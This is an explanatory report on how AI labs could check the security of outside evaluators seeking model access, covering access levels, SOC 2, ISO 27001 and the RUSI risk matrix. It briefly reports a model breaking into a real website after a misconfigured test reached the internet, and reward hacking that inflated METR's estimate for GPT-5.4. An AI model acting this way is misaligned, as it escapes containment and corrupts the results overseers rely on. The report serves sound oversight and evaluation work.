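# Security audits and certifications for outside organisations seeking access to AI labs' models

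## Who wants access, and the ways to prove good security

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They let some outside organisations (nonprofit evaluators, small research companies, university groups) examine these models, often before release. This gives the labs a second opinion, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against self-confirmation as one reason for it. But these organisations often need more access than paying customers get, and they can lose, leak or misuse whatever a lab gives them. So a lab has reason to check their security. It can send a questionnaire, ask for an accountant's report or a certificate, or inspect the organisation itself. Audits of the labs are a separate subject.

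Labs have no common rule for how an outside organisation must prove its security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes labs setting access terms ad hoc, with no shared understanding of what "adequate" access for an evaluator means. In November 2026 OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a lab (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

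### The organisations and their requests

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and what risks follow. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for this work, though labs supply access and computing credit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies how to control models whose intentions are uncertain. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a company that tests models' hacking ability. University groups also want access, but they usually have fewer people to handle security.

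The simplest request is for a model that the public cannot yet use. Evaluators also ask for versions with fewer safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, they can't tell whether it lacks a dangerous skill or is only withholding it. Some want to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Others want the internals, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Some also want the lab's own information. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October 2026 that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

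*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes giving researchers the minimum access their work requires, through interfaces that the lab controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work.

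At AL1 the outsider can query the model and read its answers but sees none of its internals. The models provided may include unfinished versions and versions without refusal training. OpenAI, for example, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. AL2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the responses of the filters that screen prompts and answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes in Britain and the United States some of this, including filter scores and details of how the safeguards work. AL3 adds full access to activations (the model's internal numbers as it processes text) and gradients (the signals training uses to adjust it), along with detailed internal documents. All three levels assume at least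 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so a real arrangement can match a level in one respect and fall short in another.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted AL3 access on a closed model. By November there was one possible example. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company Goodfire has an agreement with OpenAI to place researchers there who will analyse model internals. It is unclear whether they will get everything that AL3 includes, and their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so this may be closer to contract work than to outside evaluation.

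The levels also leave out where the work happens, which matters a great deal for security. Six METR staff now have access to Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly the same access as the lab's own risk assessors, but not to the model's architecture or customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This gives them very deep access to information, but it excludes some information that AL3 would probably include.

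### Studying a model and using it

Some outside organisations want access to a model to study it, for example by testing it for deception, while others want to use it in their research, for example to write code or check proofs. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is mostly about use. Its author guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that outside safety researchers will fall further and further behind lab employees if they have to work with the public versions.

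A commenter under the post observed that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more for studying a model than for using it. A group studying a model tends to need this deep access for only a few people over a few weeks. A group that only wants to use a model can manage with a key to query it, but it wants that key for months, for most of its staff, in the same everyday software that holds its email and code. A lab could reasonably grant either kind of access and refuse the other.

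There is some evidence that labs already give outside evaluators special access. Another commenter noted that METR had publicly reported receiving GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails for a pre-release evaluation. But the post's author knew of no evaluator that could use the best internal models to speed up its own research, even though several have good security because they handle unreleased models. The author may have missed some cases, since evaluators often cannot disclose what access they have. If the author is right, something other than weak security kept those evaluators from getting this access.

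### What a lab fears

The worst loss would be the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab. Outsiders can also leak trade secrets, either on purpose or by carrying what they learned at one lab into the next. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions the labs' worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Anyone who steals an outsider's password or key can pose as that outsider. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards for a cyberattack.

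The model itself may also act on systems outside the test. OpenAI disclosed that in a hacking exercise involving Irregular, a configuration mistake connected the test environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. Preventing this requires containment, which can fail even if an organisation guards its passwords perfectly.

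One commenter on the LessWrong post thought outsiders could add only a little to the risk a lab already takes with its own staff if, say, a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access. That holds only if the outsiders are about as careful as the employees, which the lab cannot observe directly.

### Five kinds of proof

In security auditing, a control is a specific safeguard that an organisation says it operates, such as closing people's accounts within three days of their leaving. In a self-assessment, the organisation writes that it does this and nobody else checks. In an attestation, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the organisation's description of its own controls. The usual example is SOC 2. For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the accountant judges whether the three-day rule is well designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also samples people who left over several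 months and compares their last day with the day their accounts closed.

Certification works from a published standard. For ISO 27001, the best-known one, an auditor checks that the group has a working system for finding and managing its security risks, which normally includes account removal, and the auditor's firm then issues a certificate. In a lab security review, the lab checks the group itself before granting access, using a questionnaire, evidence and a contract. The lab can set whatever requirements it likes, such as account removal within one day instead of three.

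The fifth kind of proof is official recognition, through either accreditation or a clearance. Accreditation formally recognises that a body is competent to issue certificates or carry out evaluations, so it bears mainly on the quality of that body's judgement. A clearance is a government's permission for a company to handle secrets, given after the government has vetted the company's owners, people and premises.

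| Kind of proof | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What document results | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation, or the publisher of a standard questionnaire | The organisation's own staff | A completed questionnaire or signed statement | Usually no fixed date; the reader decides when it is too old |
| Attestation (SOC 2) | The American accountants' institute, AICPA, sets criteria; the organisation picks controls to meet them | An independent accounting firm | A confidential report containing the accountant's opinion | No expiry date, but readers commonly want a report less than a year old |
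| Certification (ISO 27001) | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | A certification body | A certificate that states its scope | After three years, with yearly checks in between |
| Lab security review | The lab | The lab's staff, or consultants it hires | An internal decision and contract terms | When the contract ends or the lab looks again |
| Official recognition (accreditation or government clearance) | Accreditation: international standards bodies. Clearance: a government | Accreditation: a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. Clearance: the government's security agency | Accreditation: a certificate listing the tasks it covers. Clearance: a clearance for a company, site or person | Accreditation: reassessment at least every five years. Clearance: when the need for it ends or the government withdraws it |

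Labs publish little about their own reviews, so that row is based on how large companies generally vet suppliers. Charnock and colleagues list terms that a lab could borrow from other industries: accounts that expire after an agreed period, access limited to what the task requires, staff screening, and on-site escorts.

People often confuse these proofs. One commenter on the LessWrong post, whose team was negotiating for computing power, wondered about "obtaining SOC 2 certification", but SOC 2 produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. The confusion matters when a contract asks for one and the group has paid for the other. Scope causes worse problems, because an audit covers only the systems, people and sites that the organisation and its auditor agreed to include. A genuine certificate may cover the office but not the servers where the research happens.

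A lab may not want a security certificate or audit report. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four published conditions for outside evaluators as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. None of these is a security certificate, though the lab may well check security separately, in private.

### Twelve people ask for a key, then activations, then weights

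Suppose a research group of twelve people, with one office, a laptop each and some rented cloud storage, wants to find out whether a model conceals its reasoning. The lab's reactions in this example are conjecture.

The twelve-person group first asks for a key to an unreleased model, which is AL1 access. The weights stay on the lab's servers, and the lab can log every query and cancel the key at once. The group could still lose the key and its transcripts, which would show a rival what the new model can do, so the lab needs to know whether the group can protect them. A self-assessment with some supporting evidence might be enough. If its scope covered the place where the group stores the key, a SOC 2 Type 2 report would be stronger, because an accountant would have tested the group's security practices over months. If the group wants the version without refusals, the lab also has to ask who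 these people are and what they might do with it, which a SOC 2 report would not help answer. If they want to use the model for all their work, the key will be on twelve laptops for a year, and the lab will also have to consider every other program on those laptops.

Next the group asks for activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each of its layers for every token (a word or part of one). Anyone who holds the complete raw activations can count the layers and the numbers in each list, and so learn details of the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's team. The data is also bulky. An imaginary model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes a number, would produce 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes per million tokens. The group will keep this data in the rented cloud storage, which a certificate for the office doesn't cover.

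The lab now has to decide where the computing happens and what leaves the building. It could run the group's analysis on its own servers and send back only the results, or it could bring the researchers in. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, each sent one researcher. OpenAI had both accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which "never left the premises", as CNA reported. On terms like these, the lab relies much less on the security of the group's machines and more on the character of its researchers.

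Finally, the group asks for a copy of the weights. This goes beyond AL3, since a lab can offer activations, gradients and custom training while keeping the weights on its own servers. Once somebody has copied the file, the lab cannot recall it the way it can cancel a key. Holding the weights also gives attackers, including foreign intelligence services, a reason to target a twelve-person office they would otherwise have ignored. The lab therefore has to ask how capable an attacker the group could withstand (the research institute RAND has a five-step scale for this). Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 27001 certificate measures that. A clearance comes closer to doing so, but an American company can get one only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it.

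The lab would most likely refuse to hand over a copy of its model and offer on-site access instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. Six people from Apollo are due to work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

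## What labs, industry bodies and lawmakers have asked for so far

OpenAI, the labs' industry body and the European Union all say, in short and general terms, that they expect outside evaluators to have good security, but none of them has named a certificate or audit report that would prove it. In May 2026, a taskforce at the think tank RUSI went further and proposed that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access, but it did not specify what the assessment should contain.

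### OpenAI's contracts with outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes an appendix with parts of the contracts that outside testers sign. The company calls them illustrative excerpts, so a full contract may well contain security terms that the public cannot see. By default, testers get models that are ready or nearly ready for release. If a test requires it, they can also get non-public information or a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI writes that this deeper access requires "strict security measures" but doesn't list them. It adds that it keeps updating "those controls", which suggests that it operates at least some of them itself, perhaps by limiting what a tester's account can do.

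The published clauses are about confidentiality. A tester must use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI and take all actions "reasonably necessary" to protect it, including setting up and enforcing procedures that minimise the chance of unauthorised use or disclosure. Confidential information covers what the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the outputs of unreleased models, and the tester's own work product.

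For the twelve-person group in the earlier example, a transcript of an unreleased model's answers would be confidential from the start. The group would have to decide for itself which safeguards are reasonably necessary. It might choose a folder that only four people can open, a second login step and a date for deleting the files. The published clauses don't assign anyone to check these safeguards. If a transcript leaked, OpenAI could argue that the group had broken its contract, and the group would want to show that its precautions had been reasonable. A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate might help, though the published clauses don't require one.

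Under these duties, a group that tests a model for three weeks may have to guard its files, or delete them, years later. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

The terms of the contract are also confidential, which may be one reason the public knows so little about labs' security demands. An evaluator that had to answer a hundred security questions before OpenAI gave it a key might not be allowed to publish those questions.

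Some of OpenAI's outside testers are individuals. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company invited experts to try biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. An individual has no company to audit, so OpenAI presumably has to rely on the contract, what it knows about the person and its own control of the account.

In other cases the outsiders mainly need documents. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned a version to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the labs could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method instead. Over several weeks it sent them records of test runs and details of the fine-tuning. The main security concern in such cases is how the assessors store and share files.

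Evaluators' need for secrecy can also reduce what a lab can monitor. OpenAI offers "zero data retention" where an evaluation needs it, which normally means the company doesn't store the tester's prompts or the model's answers. This stops the lab from keeping the tester's questions, which might otherwise be used in training. But it also leaves the lab with fewer records to examine if somebody steals the tester's key.

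In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators who measure what its models can do to run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding tool. It also asks them to check for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The playbook's example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated that the model could manage tasks that take people roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

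The playbook contains nothing similar about how evaluators should protect a model or its outputs. It mentions security and confidentiality only as reasons for leaving details out of a published report. But OpenAI also says that METR and Apollo have used its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate reasoning, in evaluations since GPT-5. These traces are sensitive, so OpenAI has probably satisfied itself about the two organisations' security in some other way.

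Government institutes have also concentrated on the quality of tests. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, wrote guidance for third-party evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing, running and debugging automated tests. It recommends keeping test questions private to stop models from learning the answers in training, not to protect the lab.

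### The labs' joint position

Anthropic's four published conditions for outside evaluators do not include a security certificate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped to found, offers something closer to a shared view among the three companies. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes practices that its members use or have considered. The Forum stresses that these practices are not standards, because no standards exist yet.

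The report lists "security readiness" among the principles of an effective assessment. Assessors should follow strict rules for handling data, honour confidentiality agreements and control who can reach sensitive information. They must also "demonstrate their capacity to responsibly handle privileged access before receiving it". This asks for more than OpenAI's published clauses, since a group can sign a promise to be careful without demonstrating anything. But the Forum doesn't explain what would count as a demonstration. A lab could follow the principle by accepting a completed questionnaire, asking for a SOC 2 Type 2 report or sending someone to inspect the office.

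The Forum also writes that assessors who use their own test methods should provide "sufficient security guarantees", particularly if they get models with fewer safeguards than the public version. So the labs seem to expect more security for riskier access, as OpenAI does. To limit any damage, the report also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and protecting training data and model weights in particular.

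The Forum would like to see accreditation for assessors in the future, mainly to identify people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity. This could show a lab that a group knows how to test a model's knowledge of viruses, but the lab would still have to find out whether the group can keep the results safe.

According to the same report, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. This might help explain why the labs haven't settled on a certificate, since a strict requirement could exclude some of the few evaluators they have. But the labs have not given that reason themselves.

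### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has come closer to a formal requirement. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) sets out how developers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires labs to give internal and external model evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Labs must also give them enough information, computing power and time, with 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations. Labs have to consider the security risks of this access and take appropriate measures against them.

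Under Appendix 3.5, an independent outside evaluator counts as adequately qualified only if it knows the relevant field, has experience evaluating models, and has appropriate internal and external information security protocols. If it needs commercially confidential information, it must also have agreed to protect that information.

The Code doesn't define "appropriate" security protocols or name a standard, auditor or document. The lab appoints the evaluator, so in practice it is the first to judge whether the evaluator's protocols are appropriate. For the twelve-person group, appropriate protocols might mean two pages of rules and encrypted laptops, or a certificate that takes most of a year to get.

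A lab can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it has failed to find a qualified one. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must take the added uncertainty into account when it judges the model's risks. Because the security condition is vague, a careful lab can use it to turn away a group that would probably leak, but a reluctant lab could use it to turn away everyone and then claim this exemption. A rejected evaluator would find it hard to prove that its protocols were good enough, and a recognised certificate would give it evidence.

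The Code is also vague about access, calling for "appropriate access" without defining what this means in practice, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, reports the work of the RUSI taskforce and tries to supply the security part of that definition.

### The RUSI taskforce

The paper draws on three online workshops that RUSI held between October and December 2025. The 39 experts who contributed included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from the labs. Google supported the project, although the paper carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent Google's views. Google is one of the companies whose access terms are in question, so it had a stake in the work, which is relevant when judging how the paper assigns responsibilities.

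Hurel and colleagues consider only closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, and only evaluators and researchers outside government. They focus on attacks and mistakes by people. They recognise that a model can misbehave on its own, but mostly set this aside. The paper therefore offers little help with containment, and a group that adopted all its recommendations could still have a model break out of a badly configured test.

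The paper sorts the dangers into seven categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training a new model on the old one's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a lab's methods to build something similar. In model manipulation, an attacker alters the model, for example by hiding a backdoor in it, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards. A jailbreak gets around the model's safeguards for a single session without changing the model. Accidental exposure happens without an attacker. Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's password or key, while access persistence means that an account stays open after the work has ended. The paper adds weaponisation as a possible result of the others, meaning that somebody uses the model to do real harm, such as automating a cyberattack.

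Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these risks are hypothetical and that not all of their examples come from third-party evaluations. To illustrate stolen credentials, they cite a 2025 case in which attackers took access tokens from Salesloft, which makes a sales chatbot, and used them to copy large amounts of customer data from Salesforce accounts. The most relevant example is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave this model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak shows that the danger is real, but Meta had let the weights leave its own systems, which a lab with a closed model would be very reluctant to do.

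The main product of the workshops is a matrix that rates each kind of access against each risk. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access helps an attacker meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks an unrated combination. The number of kinds of access varies within the paper, from six in the summary to seven in the chapter on the matrix and eight in the printed matrix, which has separate rows for training data and evaluation data.

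| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
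| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and test environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

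Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access, and that querying the model and seeing evaluation results are the least risky overall. But every kind of access in their table except configuration has at least one high risk rating. Even a plain key to query the model lets its holder look for jailbreaks, and a thief could use it to collect answers for distillation.

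If the twelve-person group asked for a key, the lab could see from the top row of the matrix that it should worry most about jailbreaks, and less about theft, weaponisation and a stolen or forgotten key. The matrix works less well if the group asks for activations, because these fall under "reading internals", where theft is rated high largely because someone might copy the weights. A group that wants to study activations on the lab's own servers therefore gets the same rating as one that wants to download the model. A lab would have to separate the two before deciding how much security to ask for.

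The paper also uses the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but its AL3 includes full access to the weights, which theirs does not require, so a lab could reasonably wonder which version a group means when it asks for "AL3 access". The row for tools and test environment has no rating for stolen credentials, although this kind of access includes login tokens and another table in the paper lists credential theft among its risks. The paper describes its ratings as indicative and open to change. They come from published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement, so a lab should treat them as a checklist of things to consider, not as measured probabilities.

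The paper then pairs the risks with sets of safeguards, and marks each set as the lab's job or a joint one. The next table lists all the technical safeguards as the lab's job. It lists the procedures and contract terms as joint, with one exception.

| Risk | Technical safeguards | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; secure computing environments that block exports | Access limited to the evaluation; session logs; staff screening; rules for storing and moving transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
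| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems; interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns (lab alone) | Non-compete clauses; ban on logging data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Coordinated disclosure; a time limit on adversarial testing | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access graded by clearance or by scope of evaluation | Vetting of third parties; coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities | A deadline for reporting dual-use capabilities to the lab; legal protection for good-faith research |
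| Accidental exposure | Tools that prevent data loss; secure environments | Security training; a plan for unexpected discoveries; a security standard for third-party access | Incident notification; joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor login; hardware keys; minimal privileges | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity; a security standard for third-party access | Breach notification; joint security standards; "security posture" assessment before access |
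| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular access checks; steps for people who leave | End dates for access; identification of dormant accounts |

The paper's summary says evaluators might have sole responsibility for some safeguards, but the table lists none that are theirs alone. This could reassure a small group, because the lab would provide most of the expensive technology. The group would still have to train and screen its staff, write rules for transcripts, close accounts when people leave and report incidents. The table also has no row for model manipulation, which is odd because the ability to change a model's internals gets more high ratings than any other kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks, would cover part of that gap.

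Certificates and audit reports could cover only some of this list. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report would commonly look at staff training, login rules and the removal of former staff's accounts. A ban on using a model's answers for distillation and a deadline for reporting that a model can help with a cyberattack are specific to AI evaluation, so a lab would more naturally put them in a contract.

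For an outside organisation, the most important entry is the mandatory "security posture" assessment before access. Security posture usually means the overall state of an organisation's defences. Hurel and colleagues make both sides responsible for the assessment but don't specify who would carry it out, how often, or what would count as a pass. Each lab could send its own questionnaire and read the answers, the evaluator could pay an independent auditor and show every lab the same report, or a shared body could examine the evaluator once and send the result to all the labs. Either of the last two arrangements would save a lot of time for an evaluator that works with four labs, but only if the labs agreed on what the assessment had to cover.

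As of May 2026, labs, industry bodies and lawmakers had not agreed on security requirements for outside organisations seeking model access. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard or framework for giving third parties access to frontier models. They wrote that access decisions were ad hoc and security expectations inconsistent. Their table of safeguards lists a security standard for third-party access as something still to develop.

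To get there, they want labs, evaluators and policymakers to agree on terms for different levels of access, and then on shared practices for granting, monitoring and withdrawing it. They also want to test the matrix against real incidents as labs and evaluators report them. Because problems such as stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are familiar in cybersecurity, they urge evaluators to work with specialists in that field and adapt existing standards where possible, but they don't say which standard to start from.

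### Attempts at common rules for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). SecureBio, a member that assesses models for biological risks, helped develop the standard and has adopted it. One of its conditions is sufficient access and resources, which protects evaluators' work from labs that give them too little. To meet this condition, SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the ones the lab will release, including their tools and safeguards.

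AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, December 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

Bak-Coleman is worried that evaluators will go easy on a lab that might hire them or invite them back. If his reading is right, the same gaps also create a security problem for the lab. An evaluator with a job offer from a rival could take what they learn about an unreleased model to that rival, and a rival that controlled an evaluator might get the information even sooner. A lab would therefore have reason to ask evaluators about their owners and job offers, even if they follow AEF-1.

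In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories about evaluators who work inside labs. The Forum says that scientific objectivity, transparency, independence and protection against interference from the lab make such work credible. It says labs should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant business with them. It also calls on labs to bring in several organisations with different expertise and allow them to publish where their conclusions differ.

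Inviting several organisations should produce better evaluations, but it also means more people could leak something. A security review concerns what evaluators might do to a lab, on purpose or by accident, while the letter's opening list is about what labs might do to evaluators. The two groups talk to each other. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), is among the people Hurel and colleagues thank for their part in the RUSI taskforce.

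The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has concentrated on audits of the labs themselves. Miles Brundage and others have proposed four levels of assurance for such audits, from a short check of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if a lab tried to deceive its auditors. The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor has examined the lab, not the auditor's own security. But the deeper levels would require extensive access to non-public information, and a lab would presumably want strong evidence of the auditor's security before granting it.

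Demand for outside evaluators is likely to grow. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported that evaluators still had no uniform rules and had less power than the companies they assess. Companies that had never used an outside evaluator would have to decide for themselves which ones to trust.

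California may eventually provide some official recognition. In September 2026 it enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a bill to let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 as a bill to require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Unless the state attaches security conditions to enrolment, a lab could use such a register to identify an auditor but would still have to check how the auditor stores its keys.

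## SOC 2 reports, and what METR's shows

American software companies commonly use SOC 2 reports to reassure customers about security, so an outside organisation that wants to give a lab more than its own assurances will probably consider getting one early. Most of these reports are confidential, but METR has published its own, so anyone can see what a lab would learn from it.

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. SOC reports date from 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, and give the customers of cloud providers, payroll processors and similar companies independent assurance about how those companies protect their data. Licensed accountants write them under the standards of AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, according to a comparison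 on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). A SOC 2 report covers security and related subjects, and a SOC 3 report is a shorter version of the SOC 2 report for the public.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

The organisation starts by describing a system, meaning the hardware, software, people, data and procedures that provide a service. It chooses the system's boundaries itself, and the accountant examines only what is inside them.

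The organisation then picks from five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system computes correctly and completely), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, as the audit firm Sikich's *How TSC trust services criteria can improve your business* points out. Privacy applies only to personal information, while confidentiality can apply to any sensitive information, so a lab worried about leaked transcripts might want the report to cover confidentiality too. METR's report covers only security.

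AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists the criteria that the organisation must meet in each category. The security criteria, called the common criteria, fall into nine groups, CC1 to CC9. CC1 to CC5 follow 17 general principles of good management from COSO, an American body that writes guidance on internal control. The more technical criteria are in CC6 to CC9.

| Group | Subject | One of METR's controls |
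|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment: integrity, oversight and responsibility | Background checks on new employees |
| CC2 | Communication and information | Security training within 30 days of hire, then every year |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | A risk assessment at least once a year, including the risk of fraud |
| CC4 | Monitoring of the controls themselves | A self-assessment of controls at least once a year |
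| CC5 | Control activities: turning policies into practice | A review of security policies at least once a year |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | A review of who has access every quarter |
| CC7 | System operations: noticing and handling incidents | A test of the incident response plan at least once a year |
| CC8 | Change management | Testing and approval of software changes before they go live |
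| CC9 | Risk mitigation: disruptions and suppliers | Cybersecurity insurance |

The nine groups contain 33 criteria, which leave the details open. CC6.2, for example, requires an organisation to remove people's credentials once they are no longer authorised, but sets no deadline. Each organisation writes its own controls to meet the criteria. METR lists about 65 different controls, many of them under several criteria (its yearly risk assessment appears under six).

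The institute also publishes "points of focus", which describe what meeting a criterion usually involves. The audit firm Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that an organisation doesn't have to address all of them. The organisation and its accountant decide whether the controls meet the criterion in substance, and a small organisation can have a simpler governance structure than a large one. This makes SOC 2 feasible for a group of twelve people, but leaves a lot to the accountant's judgement.

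Finally, the organisation's managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The accountant gathers evidence and gives an opinion on both points.

### Types, exceptions and cloud hosts

The test period of a Type 2 report varies. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) covers twelve months, Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers six, and Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) covers three. A lab therefore has to check the dates as well as the type. A short period may leave very little to test in a small group. If nobody left the twelve-person group during a three-month period, the accountant would have no departures to check and only one quarterly access review.

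A Type 2 report includes a table of the accountant's tests and their results. When a test shows that a control failed, the accountant records an exception. Suppose five people left the group during the year and one kept an account for 20 days after leaving instead of three. The accountant would note one failure out of five, and the managers could add an explanation, for instance that the account gave access to nothing sensitive.

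The accountant then decides whether the group still met the criterion. If, for example, the quarterly review would have caught the forgotten account anyway, the opinion can remain unqualified, or "clean", despite the exception. Otherwise the accountant qualifies the opinion, which means it holds except for the problem described. If the problems affect the whole system, the accountant can give an adverse opinion, and an accountant who can't get enough evidence can decline to give any opinion. So a lab that only asks whether a group "has SOC 2" could miss both the exceptions and a qualified opinion.

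Most small organisations rent their servers, so part of their security depends on the cloud company. Accountants usually "carve out" that company, which means the report names it and lists what it must do for the organisation's own controls to be enough, but the accountant doesn't examine whether it does those things. An accountant can also examine the cloud company's controls, but a company the size of Amazon is unlikely to agree to that for one small customer. The customer normally reads the cloud company's own SOC 2 report instead.

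### METR's Type 1 report

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* describes controls as of 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance, an audit firm in Tampa, Florida, signed its opinion on 16 December 2025. METR had about 30 staff.

The report covers the Production Inspect Action platform, which METR uses to run its evaluations. The platform includes the machines on which AI agents attempt test tasks, the databases that store the results, a web viewer for reading them, and a program called Middleman that passes requests to the models. The report excludes developer sandboxes (areas where engineers try things out), non-production accounts, and anything that supports the platform only indirectly. If a researcher copied a transcript into a sandbox, that copy would be outside the systems the accountant examined.

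METR gives numbers for many of its safeguards:

- It applies critical security patches within three days of identifying the need for them, and other patches within seven.
- It removes leavers' access to all systems in scope within three days.
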